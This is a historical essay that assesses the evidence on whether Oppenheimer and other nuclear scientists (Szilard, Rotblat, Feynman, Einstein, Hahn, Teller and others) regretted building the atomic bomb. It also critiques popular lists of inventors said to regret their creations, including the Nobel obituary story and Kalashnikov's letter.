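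Having built the bomb troubled him less, but it still troubled him. He feared that Trinity might fail through some blunder and mislead the government about what was possible, but he would have been content if the test had shown that nobody could make such a weapon. He remembered finding a turtle on its back in the desert that morning, probably knocked over by the blast, and setting it upright because "we had done enough harm for one night". He may have wondered aloud, on a walk with his brother Frank, whether his coming to Los Alamos had made any difference.

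No audio of the interview is known to exist. The American Institute of Physics' *Robert Oppenheimer on the Manhattan Project* describes the replies as reasonably complete, with some transcription errors, and the questions as abridged. The transcript is therefore good evidence of what he thought in 1960, but weaker evidence of his exact words.

Kai Bird, who wrote *American Prometheus* with Martin Sherwin, had not used the interview, and the passage about a negotiated peace surprised him. *J. Robert Oppenheimer Oral Histories Still Spark Discussion to This Day* (Daniel, 2026) describes an event at which Bird wondered what documents Oppenheimer had seen by 1960 that made him say this. At the same event, Oppenheimer's grandson Charles said his grandfather had regarded making the weapon as his duty and "did not apologize".

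The other two interviews add less on this subject. The 1963 interview is about quantum physics and Oppenheimer's early career, and the 1966 one is about Fermi. The American Institute of Physics' *The AIP Oppenheimer interviews* (2026) says not to expect startling revelations for scholars, who could already consult all three. But one remark from 1966 bears on the Panel's advice. Oppenheimer said that Fermi had tended to assume the military and the government must know what they were doing, and had later lost this confidence. In 1960 he had said much the same of the whole Panel, which he described as believing it was dealing with a government "that knew what it was up to".

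In September 1960 Oppenheimer visited Japan, and on his first day in Tokyo a reporter asked how he felt about coming as a man responsible for the bombs. According to Japan Today, he answered that the visit had not changed "my sense of anguish about my part in this whole piece of history" and had not "fully made me regret my responsibility for the technical success of the enterprise". He added that he felt bad, but no worse than he had the night before.

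He said this in front of a group of reporters, so it is better attested than anything he said to Truman. It is also unusually precise. His anguish about "my part" is agent-regret, but in the next sentence he declines to say he regrets making the bomb work. The word "fully" leaves a little room for doubt.

Oppenheimer's hosts advised him against visiting Hiroshima. In Osaka, a young American whose family lived there handed him an invitation, with an assurance that the people of Hiroshima bore no animosity towards any individual. He declined, but a local newspaper quoted him as saying that he would have wished to visit the city quietly, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. He told another audience that he had "profound doubts" whether civilisation had a future.

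### An apology in 1964?

In June 2024 the Japanese broadcaster NHK reported that Oppenheimer had apologised in tears to survivors of the bombings. The story comes from Yoko Teichler, who interpreted for a group of survivors touring the United States and other countries in 1964. In a 2015 video, she describes a private meeting between Oppenheimer and Naomi Shono, a physicist from Hiroshima who had survived the bombing. She says that tears ran down Oppenheimer's face and that he apologised profusely. According to Pressenza (2024), which relayed the NHK report, he said "I'm sorry" repeatedly.

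The meeting almost certainly took place. Morita (2024), in *Oppenheimer tearfully apologized to Hiroshima atomic bomb survivors*, reports that archives hold a letter to Oppenheimer about Shono's wish to see him, and an itinerary on which Shono had written down a private meeting for 5 June. Shono also mentioned the meeting in his old school's newsletter. The tears and the apology are less certain, because they depend on one witness speaking 51 years later. The words are also ambiguous, since "I'm sorry" can admit fault or simply offer condolences. Teichler, who was in the room, took it as an apology, which is some evidence that it was one. But Oppenheimer may have been apologising for the bombing and not for building the bomb.

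### Television in 1965

Twenty years after Hiroshima, Oppenheimer told CBS News that the government had decided to use the bomb in good faith and on the best evidence it had. The decision was "certainly cruel", but he was still not confident "that a better course was then open". He sounds surer of this than he had been with Cahn five years earlier, though he had warned Cahn that his later view of Japan might be wrong. He also said that nobody who had played a meaningful part in over 100,000 deaths could think of it with ease. "I believe we had a great cause to do this," he said, but he did not think the scientists' consciences should be "entirely easy".

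In 1965 NBC broadcast an interview in which Oppenheimer recalled the Trinity test with a line from the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture, "Now I am become death, the destroyer of worlds." He is on film saying this, but it is much less certain that he thought of the line at the test in 1945. His brother Frank, who was with him at Trinity, remembered only that they had said, "It worked." William Laurence of the New York Times interviewed Oppenheimer a few hours after the explosion, and in 1959 claimed that he would never forget the "shattering impact" of the quotation. Yet Laurence had left it out of his newspaper report of September 1945 and his 1946 book. According to Physics Today's *Oppenheimer reflects on his early career* (2026), the story first appeared in a 1948 profile in Time and became famous ten years later through a popular history by Robert Jungk.

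In the Gita, the god Krishna speaks the line to Prince Arjuna, who does not want to fight a war against his own relatives and teachers. Krishna tells him that he must, because fighting is a soldier's duty and the fate of others is not Arjuna's to decide. Krishna then reveals himself in his terrible form as death, and Arjuna agrees to fight. In *Oppenheimer and the Gita*, Wellerstein (2014) therefore identifies Oppenheimer with the reluctant prince, who is awed into doing his duty, whereas people usually hear the line as Oppenheimer's confession that he is the destroyer.

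Oppenheimer's explanations support this reading. In the NBC interview he introduced the line by saying that Vishnu (incarnated as Krishna) was trying to persuade the prince to do his duty. He had told Cahn that in the Gita a man's soul depends on whether he does his duty, "but not by whether he does harm". Hijiya thinks that Oppenheimer used this philosophy to ease his conscience while he built the bomb. Wellerstein is not completely convinced, and suspects that this is a weighty explanation for ordinary inconsistency. On either view, the line is closer to a justification than to an expression of regret.

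### Did he regret it?

There is a strong case that Oppenheimer never regretted his wartime work. Wellerstein writes that he "never, ever said" that he regretted having built the bomb or recommended its use. Physics Today's *Why the fascination with Oppenheimer?* (2023) finds ambivalence in his remarks but no explicit regret. Hijiya cites an August 1965 magazine article as evidence that Oppenheimer maintained to the end of his life that he had done the right thing. The Tokyo and CBS interviews, in which he answered direct questions in public, also support this view.

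Those who think that Oppenheimer's anguish amounted to regret can reply that people who regret something do not always use the word. He spoke of blood, sin and anguish over some twenty years, to audiences as different as a president and a room of Japanese reporters, and he may have wept in front of a survivor. The best evidence for this view is the Cahn interview, in which he said that with better information he would have tried to avoid using the bomb. That statement also weakens Wellerstein's claim about the recommendation. Thorpe takes a position between the two, observing that Oppenheimer always repeated the official justification, that the bombings had saved lives by making an invasion unnecessary, yet conveyed anguish and was "scripting his own tragic role".

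Much of the disagreement over Oppenheimer's regret disappears once we specify what he regretted. He chiefly regretted the way the United States used the bomb and the lack of a proper warning. He said in 1965 that the bomb had been built for a great cause, and there is no good evidence that he would have refused the work knowing only what he knew in 1943. He did say that he would have given different advice in June 1945 if he had known what he learned later.

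It is less clear whether Oppenheimer accepted blame. His remarks about "known sin" and uneasy consciences suggest that he accepted some, but he spread it over the whole profession and told Cahn that the decision had belonged to others. The record therefore supports agent-regret about his part and conditional regret about the bomb's use. It supports remorse only if we give considerable weight to Teichler's memory or Truman's. People who cite him as wishing he had never built the bomb are claiming more than he is known to have said.

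Oppenheimer regretted harm that had already happened, but he also feared worse to come, and he warned consistently about an arms race from August 1945 onwards. Those warnings did not depend on any change of heart about Los Alamos. When asked late in life about talks to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, he said they were twenty years too late and should have taken place "the day after Trinity".

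## What other nuclear physicists said and did

In June 1945, five weeks before the Trinity test, a committee of scientists in Chicago warned the government that a surprise attack on Japan might make any agreement to control nuclear weapons impossible. They worked at the Metallurgical Laboratory, where Fermi's team had achieved the first chain reaction. Some other physicists left the project, some stayed and later wished they had left, and some defended their weapons for the rest of their lives. The dates of their statements matter because hindsight may have strongly influenced confessions made decades later, but not an objection made in June 1945.

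### Objections before Hiroshima

James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had emigrated from Nazi Germany, chaired the committee, whose seven members included Szilard and Seaborg. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), dated 11 June, warned mainly of an arms race. It argued that secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years, because scientists in other countries already understood the basic physics, and that the country could not monopolise the world's uranium. A larger stock of bombs would not make it safe either, because a rival with fewer bombs would have more reason to strike first. The committee believed that only an international agreement could prevent nuclear war, and it doubted that other countries would trust a government that had secretly prepared such an indiscriminate weapon and suddenly used it. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on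 a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations.

The committee left open the possibility of bombing Japan after a demonstration, if the United Nations and the American public approved. A less familiar part of its advice was that if an agreement was out of reach, even a demonstration might be a mistake, since it would start the arms race at once, whereas silence would give the United States time to increase its lead. Humanitarian objections took up little of the report. *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016) calls it the seminal document on nuclear arms control. Its main forecast, that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, was good, as the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

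Franck and his colleagues anticipated the complaint that it was strange for scientists to start work on a weapon and then object to its use. They replied that they had hurried because they feared a German bomb. A censor blacked out the next sentence, which Wellerstein deciphered in a later update to *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (2012). In it, the committee feared that unannounced use of the bomb might lead other nations to see the United States as "a nascent Germany", though Wellerstein is not quite sure of the word "nascent". The sentence gave away no technical secret. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published the report without it in May 1946.

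The committee expressed no regret for building the bomb, but it said that scientists could no longer disclaim responsibility for how others used their discoveries, as they had in the past. Oppenheimer's Scientific Panel advised against the committee's proposal five days later.

Szilard then tried to reach the president directly with a petition. He knew by then that he could not dissuade the government from bombing Japanese cities, but he wanted the scientists to go on record against it on moral grounds. An Oak Ridge scientist's memoir, hosted by Indiana University, quotes this explanation. The first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked Truman to rule out using atomic bombs in the present phase of the war and gathered 59 signatures. In *Szilard petition, cover letter* (Szilard, 1945), he reminded colleagues at other sites that people condemned ordinary Germans for failing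 to protest against the Nazis, and said he thought scientists who kept silent about the bomb would have less excuse.

Szilard weakened the demand to win more support. The final version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), conceded that atomic attacks might be effective and that the country might be forced to make them. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Seventy people signed, including Szilard and the future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner, as well as technicians and research assistants. Of the seven members of Franck's committee, only Szilard and J. J. Nickson signed, perhaps because the others preferred to argue from policy rather than morality.

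Truman never saw the petition. According to *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016), Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves held it until August, when Stimson's assistant filed it as secret. The military had stopped people from circulating it at Oak Ridge, on the ground that it revealed the existence of a usable bomb. Groves was also looking for a reason to punish Szilard. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard* reproduces a letter of 4 July in which Groves asked Churchill's scientific adviser about a meeting with Szilard.

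The other signers had less protection. Lists in the Army's files sort them into "Important" and "Not Important" and often give the date they left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's petition, infers that officials used the lists for retaliation. That is plausible, though the lists alone cannot prove it. Few signers worked on weapons after the war, some because they could not get a security clearance and others because they did not want one.

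Meanwhile Compton had asked the chemist Farrington Daniels to find out what the Chicago scientists thought. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reported 150 votes on five ways of using the new weapon.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use it in the way that is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
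| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate it publicly, but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Daniels dated the vote to Thursday 18 July, but the 18th was a Wednesday. Nagamiya (2026), in *The Atomic Bomb*, gives 12 July, which was a Thursday. He also says that about 40 per cent of the scientists opposed using the bomb against Japan or hesitated about it, which matches the total for the last three options. But the first three options, which all allowed full use at least as a last resort, received 87 per cent of the votes. The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", was ambiguous, because it could mean an explosion over an empty base or an attack on a single town. A voter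 who took it to mean an attack on a town chose something close to what happened at Hiroshima.

The poll is also a poor guide to the rest of the project. Daniels relied on eight section chiefs to show the questions to some of their staff, and nobody at Los Alamos took part. By 1945 the Chicago laboratory had finished its main task, which gave its scientists more time and distance for second thoughts, as Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) points out. None of the poll's options concerned whether the scientists should have built the bomb.

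Szilard's view did not change. On the day of the Hiroshima bombing, he wrote to Gertrud Weiss, his future wife, that it was "one of the greatest blunders of history". In 1949 he published a short story, "My Trial as a War Criminal", in which he imagined being prosecuted for his part in the Manhattan Project.

### Leaving Los Alamos, or never going

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team in early 1944. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay about leaving the project, describes a dinner that March at which Groves said that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because thousands of Russian soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany. Niels Bohr also talked to him about the danger of an arms race. When it became evident towards the end of 1944 that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, Rotblat asked to go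 home, and he left before the end of the year.

The head of intelligence at Los Alamos then produced a file that accused Rotblat of being a spy who planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that the agents had invented conversations, but he had broken a security rule by meeting a friend in Santa Fe without reporting it. He agreed to tell colleagues that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He moved into medical physics, where he could decide how others would apply his work, and helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament.

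Rotblat wrote this account forty years after the events, and *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that his own papers contradict some aspects of it. In the essay he conceded that he might not have Groves's exact words at the dinner, but in an interview that Lamperti (2012) quotes in *Thoughts on Making the Bomb*, he said that he remembered them "to this day". His case is unusual because he left, and none of this casts doubt on that. His motive is harder to establish, because the official reason was worry about his wife, who died in the Holocaust, and that worry was real.

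In *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History), recorded in 1989, Rotblat said that he had worked on the bomb only because he feared the Germans. His fear weakened at Los Alamos, where he saw how much money and labour the Americans needed and doubted that Germany could match them in the middle of a war. His decision to leave followed from his reason for joining.

Rotblat was less clear about whether he should have joined. He regretted the bomb's use more than his own part in the project, and admitted little blame. When he won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, he told Wilkie and Connor (1995, *The man who disowned his brainchild*) that the bombing of Hiroshima had left him devastated but "angry rather than guilty", because he had not expected anyone to use the bomb on civilians without warning. In the 1985 essay he wrote of "the mistakes we made then", but said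 he could not guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation.

Isidor Rabi turned down Oppenheimer's offer to become associate director at Los Alamos and stayed at the Massachusetts laboratory that was developing radar, mainly because he thought the Allies could lose the war without radar. He also disliked bombing, because a bomb "falls on the just and the unjust". Lamperti admires him but notes that he was inconsistent. Rabi knew that his radar helped aircraft to bomb German cities, he visited Los Alamos as a consultant, and he accepted the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a way to end the war quickly. In 1949, however, he and Fermi called the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light".

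### Those who carried on

Rotblat asked why nobody else left. The reason he heard most often was curiosity, as many colleagues wanted to see whether their calculations were right and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A few agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that these people, who had what he called a social conscience, were a minority, and that most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. According to a 2001 article in Physics Today, inertia also kept people on the project, since they had come so far and wanted to see the result.

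Robert Wilson, the head of experimental physics at Los Alamos, came from a Quaker background and had organised a meeting there on the bomb's impact on civilisation. The news of Hiroshima depressed him deeply. He later said of May 1945, "I'd like to have stopped. I can't understand why I didn't." Twenty-five years after Trinity he wrote that the defeat of Germany had never made him reconsider his work, and that as far as he knew none of his friends had raised the question either. Wilson, who did not know about Rotblat's departure, thought at least one of the hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos might have left. He wrote, "I regret now that I did not do so."

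Wilson may have remembered his conduct as worse than it was. In Lamperti's account of the Los Alamos meetings, Oppenheimer argued that the project should continue even after Germany's defeat, because the world needed to know how terrible the bomb was, and Wilson let himself be persuaded. If so, somebody had raised the question of whether to continue. Perhaps Wilson had settled it before May and saw no need to reopen it, and later remembered only that he had kept working.

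Richard Feynman, who had worked at Los Alamos as a young theorist, made a similar confession in a 1981 BBC interview. He had joined because of the danger from Germany, and did not think that decision was wrong. He said it was immoral to have forgotten that reason. When Germany surrendered, he "simply didn't think", and it never occurred to him to ask why he was still working on the bomb.

Everyone at Los Alamos knew in May 1945 that Germany had surrendered, and Wilson and Feynman blamed themselves for not acting on this or even considering it. Because their regret does not depend on anything they learned too late, it is closer to remorse than most of what Oppenheimer said. However, it concerns only the last three months of the work, not the first two years.

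Some of their colleagues expressed unease much sooner. Willie Higinbotham, an electronics specialist, wrote to his mother from Los Alamos that he was "not a bit proud" of their work and that its only justification had been "to beat the rest of the world to a draw". *Historical Objections from Scientists Working on the First Bomb* (Los Alamos Study Group) reprints the letter from Robert Jungk's 1958 history. Because the letter was private, it is good evidence of how he felt, and it mixes regret with a defence of the decision. Higinbotham later led an association of about a hundred Los Alamos scientists who campaigned to explain the weapon to the public.

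Another letter shows how hard it can be to tell regret from persuasion. On 9 August 1945, when an American aircraft bombed Nagasaki, three canisters of instruments came down by parachute, each containing a copy of an unsigned letter. Luis Alvarez and two fellow physicists, Robert Serber and Philip Morrison, had written it to Ryokichi Sagane, a Japanese physicist who had worked with Alvarez in California. They lamented the use of so beautiful a discovery, then warned that atomic bombs would rain down on Japan unless it surrendered. Nagamiya recounts that Sagane took the letter as a sincere message from friends. It may have been sincere, but they wrote it to frighten the Japanese high command.

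### Einstein's "one great mistake" and Hahn's distress

Einstein had much less to do with the bomb than any of these men. He signed the letter to Roosevelt in August 1939, a month before the war in Europe began, but took no part in the Manhattan Project. In March 1947 he told Newsweek that he would not have lifted a finger if he had known that the Germans would fail to make an atomic bomb. This is a clear case of conditional regret, since it depends on a fact that nobody could have known when he signed the letter. In 1952 he wrote to the Japanese magazine Kaizo that he had always been a convinced pacifist but had seen no alternative to acting as he did.

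The chemist Linus Pauling visited Einstein in Princeton in November 1954 and recorded the conversation in his diary. According to Pauling, Einstein said he had made "one great mistake" when he signed the letter, but that there was some justification, because of the danger that the Germans would make the bomb. People who quote only the first half turn this into a plain confession. The note is second-hand, but Pauling wrote it soon after the conversation, and it fits what Einstein had told Newsweek. Since Einstein immediately gave his reason for signing, he probably meant that the decision had turned out badly, not that it was wrong from the start. Lamperti similarly thinks that, with hindsight, there is a strong case that the Allies should not have built the bomb, but he cannot see how anyone could have justified that choice in 1940 or 1941.

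In a more popular quotation, Einstein says that if only he had known, he would have become a watchmaker. The usual source is the New Statesman of April 1965, ten years after he died, so it is much weaker evidence than Newsweek or Pauling's diary. He did make similar remarks about other things. In 1924 he told the physicist Max Born that if electrons really chose their own moment to jump, he would rather be a cobbler, or work in a gaming house, than be a physicist. In a 1954 letter to The Reporter magazine, he wrote that if he were young again he would become a plumber or a pedlar rather than a scientist. He was protesting against the political pressure on American scholars, not commenting on the bomb. The watchmaker quotation may be a garbled version of one of these remarks, or a separate one that nobody wrote down at the time.

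Otto Hahn had even less to do with the weapon. He had helped to discover fission but never tried to build a bomb for either side. In August 1945 the British were holding him with nine other German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, where hidden microphones recorded their conversations. The officer in charge, Major T. H. Rittner, told Hahn about Hiroshima before dinner on 6 August, and reported that the news shattered him. Hahn felt personally responsible for the deaths of hundreds of thousands of people, and said that he had contemplated suicide when he first realised what his discovery could lead to. Rittner gave him a good deal of alcohol to calm him. Later that evening Hahn told a colleague that he thanked God "on my bended knees" that they had not made a uranium bomb.

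The account of Hahn's guilt is Rittner's summary, not a transcript, but Rittner wrote it at the time and had no obvious reason to invent it. Hahn resembles Williams's lorry driver more closely than the others do. He had done careful research with no weapon in mind, and other people had turned it into a bomb in another country, yet he still felt responsible for the deaths. His distress is strong evidence of agent-regret, but it doesn't show that he did anything wrong in 1938.

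### Teller, Bethe, Sakharov and Bainbridge

Edward Teller worked on the hydrogen bomb for years and championed it for the rest of his life, but he regretted not collecting signatures for the petition at Los Alamos in 1945. Szilard had asked him to collect them, but Teller consulted Oppenheimer, who told him that scientists had no business meddling in politics. Teller later told an interviewer that he was ashamed of having let Oppenheimer talk him out of "the right intention", the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports.

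Teller's reply to Szilard in July 1945 complicates the story. He wrote that he had no hope of clearing his conscience and that no amount of protest would "save our souls". He also suggested that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to convince people that another war would be fatal. Perhaps he was repeating what Oppenheimer had told him, but he presented these views as his own. By the time he blamed Oppenheimer, the two had long been enemies, since Teller had testified against him at the 1954 security hearing.

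Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, recalled that people there "were very happy" when they heard about Hiroshima. Films of the city then sobered them, although the destruction was close to what they had calculated. According to the historian Silvan Schweber, quoted by the Los Alamos Study Group, Bethe and most of his colleagues concluded that nobody must ever wage a nuclear war. The hydrogen bomb troubled Bethe's conscience more. He turned down an invitation to work on it in 1949, joined the work after the Korean War began, and later said he still felt he had done the wrong thing. In 1995, on the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, he called on scientists in all countries to stop developing nuclear weapons.

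Andrei Sakharov helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became the best-known dissident in the Soviet Union. He wrote in his memoirs that he had believed the weapon was vital to a balance of power. The tests troubled him because he had calculated that their fallout would eventually kill people far away. In 1962 he tried to stop a test that he thought duplicated another one. When he failed, he put his head on his desk and wept. He was ashamed that he had failed to prevent what he called a terrible crime, which is different from regretting that he had built the bomb.

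Kenneth Bainbridge directed the Trinity test. Just after the explosion, when the bomb had not yet killed anyone, he told Oppenheimer, "Now we are all sons of bitches." He later explained that he meant posterity would forget that the scientists had worked hard on a weapon that would shorten the war, and would see only unfeeling people who had made something unspeakable. He expected condemnation and thought that everyone who had contributed must share it. According to Physics Today, he never expressed explicit regret for his wartime work.

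John von Neumann, who had worked on the plutonium bomb, distrusted all such talk and made the jibe about professing guilt to claim credit. His friend Stanislaw Ulam reported it in memoirs published almost twenty years after von Neumann's death, so the exact wording is uncertain. The suspicion is reasonable, because a man who says he has blood on his hands is also telling his listeners how important he was. It could apply to some of Oppenheimer's public remarks, though a vain confession may still be true. But it hardly fits Einstein, who insisted that his whole contribution was one signature, Feynman, who confessed to not having thought, or Hahn, who broke down in front of his jailer.

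### What they regretted

For eleven of these scientists, the table below answers the four questions about a maker's regret. Where one changed his mind or left no clear answer, the entry gives the most likely reading of what he said.

| Scientist | What did he regret? | Would he act otherwise, knowing only what he knew then? | Did he accept blame? | Was the harm done or feared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
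| Franck | Nothing that he expressed in 1945 | Does not arise | Responsibility, but not blame | Feared |
| Szilard | The use of the bomb on cities | No sign of it | Unclear | Feared, then done |
| Rotblat | Mainly the use | Probably not | Very little | Done, and worse feared |
| Einstein | Signing the letter to Roosevelt | No | Some, with an excuse | Done, and worse feared |
| Wilson | Not leaving when Germany surrendered | Yes | Yes | Done |
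| Feynman | Not reconsidering when Germany surrendered | Yes | Yes | Done |
| Hahn | The consequences of discovering fission | No sign of it | Yes, according to Rittner | Done |
| Teller | Not circulating the petition | Yes | Yes, but he also blamed Oppenheimer | Done |
| Bethe | Working on the hydrogen bomb | Probably | Yes | Feared |
| Sakharov | Failing to stop a test | No, because he had tried | Shame more than blame | Feared |
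| Bainbridge | Nothing explicit | No sign of it | A share of any condemnation | Feared |

On a generous count, five of the eleven regretted some contribution to making a weapon. Einstein regretted his letter, Hahn regretted what came of his discovery, and Bethe regretted his work on the hydrogen bomb, while Wilson and Feynman regretted carrying on after Germany's defeat. Another four regretted the use of the bomb or their own failure to prevent harm. Szilard and Rotblat regretted the attacks on Japan, Teller regretted his silence, and Sakharov regretted the test he could not stop. Franck and Bainbridge expressed no clear regret. None of the eleven is on record as saying he should have refused to help build an atomic bomb, given what people knew when the Manhattan Project began.

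These eleven are famous men whose letters, interviews and memoirs survive, and several are famous partly because they spoke about their consciences, so they do not represent all the scientists who worked on nuclear weapons. If Rotblat was right that most of his colleagues felt no scruples, a representative table would have many more rows like Bainbridge's. Other scientists may have regretted the work deeply and left physics without speaking about it. Nagamiya heard from a friend in Berkeley that about half of the young physicists of that generation gave up physics after the bombing, but most of them left no statement that anyone could check. His account is hearsay, and he warns that his own view of their feelings may be speculation.

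## Inventors in other fields, and what lists of them can show

Popular articles about inventors who regretted their creations list the atomic bomb alongside the office cubicle and the typeface Comic Sans. They are mostly light reading, but they make regret look like a pattern in the history of technology, and some writers extend the pattern to AI. Shaked's *From nuclear fallout to emoji callouts* discusses Oppenheimer, Nobel, and the inventors of pepper spray and the emoticon before turning to AI developers, who supposedly now feel a similar guilt.

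One such article, *10 inventors who apologized for their inventions* (Kane, 2015), published by the business magazine Fortune, lists single-serve coffee pods, the American Mother's Day, pop-up advertisements, the mobile game Flappy Bird, office cubicles, Comic Sans, the labradoodle, pepper spray, the emoticon and the AK-47 rifle. Another, loveMONEY's *19 inventors who hated their world-changing creations*, repeats all ten and adds nine entries, including dynamite, the aeroplane and two on the atomic bomb. It promises to explain why the inventors wish they had left these ideas "firmly on the scrap heap".

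Few of the entries fit the titles. Kane quotes only one of the ten inventors apologising, Ethan Zuckerman, who wrote the code for a pop-up advertisement. Some of the others express regret. John Sylvan, who developed the coffee pods, said he sometimes felt bad "that I ever did it", and Wally Conron, who bred the first labradoodles, said he had done a lot of damage. But Robert Propst, who designed the cubicle, and Kamran Loghman, who helped to develop pepper spray for the FBI, regretted what other people did with their work. Propst blamed the companies that kept shrinking the cubicle, and Loghman objected to police using the spray on peaceful protesters.

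Vincent Connare, the designer of Comic Sans, hardly belongs on either list. He told the Wall Street Journal that people who love the typeface don't know much about typography, and that people who hate it don't either and should find another hobby. loveMONEY prints only the first half of that remark. Its list also includes the designer of the Chopper bicycle, who said it was too heavy to ride very far, and John McAfee, who found his own anti-virus software annoying, but neither complaint amounts to regret for having made the product.

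The lists also draw on one another, so an inventor's appearance on several of them is only weak evidence that the inventor felt regret. 24/7 Tempo's *The Creators of These Popular Inventions Wish They Never Made Them* cites Fortune as a source, and loveMONEY appears to have republished its list as *From AI to the AK-47*.

### Nobel and the obituary

In the usual story, a French newspaper confused Alfred Nobel with his brother Ludvig, who died in Cannes in April 1888, and ran an obituary headlined "The merchant of death is dead". Alfred read it, was appalled, and left his fortune to found the Nobel Prizes. *6 Scientists Who Regret Their Greatest Inventions* presents the headline as fact. But according to *Did a Premature Obituary Inspire the Nobel Prize?* (Andrews, 2016), historians have never found an original copy of the obituary. *Between Research and Responsibility* (Sachs, 2024) traces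 the story's spread to two biographies, published by Nicholas Halasz in 1959 and Kenne Fant in 1991. The Nobel Foundation attributed the obituary to a newspaper whose title means "Daily Nonsense", but nobody has found that newspaper either.

A milder notice does seem to have appeared in Le Figaro on 15 April 1888. The newspaper reportedly announced that Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, had died, described him as a man who "can not very easily pass for a benefactor of humanity", and corrected the mistaken report of his death the next day. Sachs took the wording from a post on a question-and-answer website, which is a weak source, but anyone with access to the newspaper's archive can check it.

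Whether the notice influenced Nobel is conjecture. He never publicly explained why he founded the prizes, and he signed his will in November 1895, more than seven years after the notice appeared. Andrews mentions other possible influences, such as an award Nobel received from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences in 1868 and his long friendship with Bertha von Suttner, an Austrian writer and peace campaigner. Sachs thinks that Suttner mattered most and that Nobel would never have rewritten his will over a few lines in a newspaper. That is also a guess about Nobel's state of mind, though the letters to Suttner give it some support.

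In those letters Nobel called war the greatest of all crimes, but he showed little remorse for making explosives and munitions. In the early 1890s he told Suttner that his factories might end war sooner than her peace congresses, because nations would disband their troops once two armies could destroy each other in a second. loveMONEY quotes this as a sign that he was "conflicted", but it reads more like a defence of his business and an early version of the argument for nuclear deterrence.

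The idea that Nobel founded the prizes to atone for dynamite is older than either biography. At a 1933 dinner for the centenary of Nobel's birth, Einstein said that Nobel's soul "might have been depressed" because his invention had helped powers he considered destructive (JTA, *Prof Einstein Lauds Nobel on Anniversary*). In a speech in December 1945 he was more definite, saying that Nobel had founded his awards to atone and to relieve his conscience, and that physicists were now in a similar position (quoted in Open Culture, *Listen as Albert Einstein Calls for Peace and Social Justice in 1945*, 2013). Hiroshima gave Einstein a strong reason to see Nobel this way, but it was not evidence about Nobel's motives.

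The legend still affects arguments about AI. Yossi Keshet, an AI researcher, told Shaked that the remorse of AI entrepreneurs does not compare with Oppenheimer's or Nobel's, because people who earn vast sums from their work don't regret it. But Nobel owned nearly a hundred factories and left an estate worth about $265 million in today's money. His example doesn't support Keshet's argument, because either he felt no remorse or he regretted work that had made him rich.

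Ascanio Sobrero has a better claim to a place on these lists, but neither specimen includes him. He discovered nitroglycerin, the explosive liquid in dynamite, and an early test scarred his face. He thought it too dangerous for practical use and kept it secret for over a year before publishing in 1847. Sachs quotes him as saying later that when he thought of the people killed in nitroglycerin explosions, he was "almost ashamed to admit to be its discoverer". This is agent-regret, and perhaps remorse. Nobel also had reason to fear nitroglycerin, since an explosion at his family's factory in 1864 killed his younger brother Emil. Nobel invented dynamite by soaking the liquid into a porous earth, which made it much safer to carry. Dynamite helped prevent the kind of accidents that distressed Sobrero, but it also gave armies and terrorists a new explosive.

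### Kalashnikov's letter

Mikhail Kalashnikov designed the AK-47 for the Soviet army, and it has since spread all over the world. For most of his life he defended the rifle and blamed politicians for the violence. Near the end of his life, he wrote to Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, that his spiritual pain was unbearable. He kept asking whether he, an Orthodox believer, "was to blame for their deaths" if his rifle had taken people's lives. He died in December 2013, and a Russian newspaper published the letter the following month. Within a day the letter had prompted another list, The Independent's *Kalsahnikov to the cubicle*.

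Kalashnikov asked the patriarch about his guilt, but some of the lists treat the question as settled. loveMONEY writes that he felt pain about being "responsible for their deaths", and Shaked writes that he regretted inventing the rifle. The quoted passages contain neither statement. The Church answered through a spokesman, who said that it supports the creators of weapons that protect the Fatherland.

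The letter is still the best evidence in either specimen of regret for an invention that has killed many people. It was a private letter to a religious leader, so Kalashnikov had less reason to perform than he had in interviews as a national hero. But the wording may not be entirely his, since press reports at the time said his daughter thought a priest had helped him write it. The letter also doesn't necessarily contradict his earlier denials, because he could have believed that politicians start wars and still wondered whether he shared the guilt for arming them.

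### Wright, Galston and Zuckerman

loveMONEY opens with Orville Wright, who lived to see aircraft bomb cities in the Second World War. Shared's *11 Inventors Who Ended Up Regretting Their Most Famous Creations* connects his regrets with the First World War instead. Grunge's *Things Scientists Wish They Hadn't Discovered* includes his brother Wilbur as well, among scientists who "wished they could take it all back", although Wilbur died in 1912, before either war.

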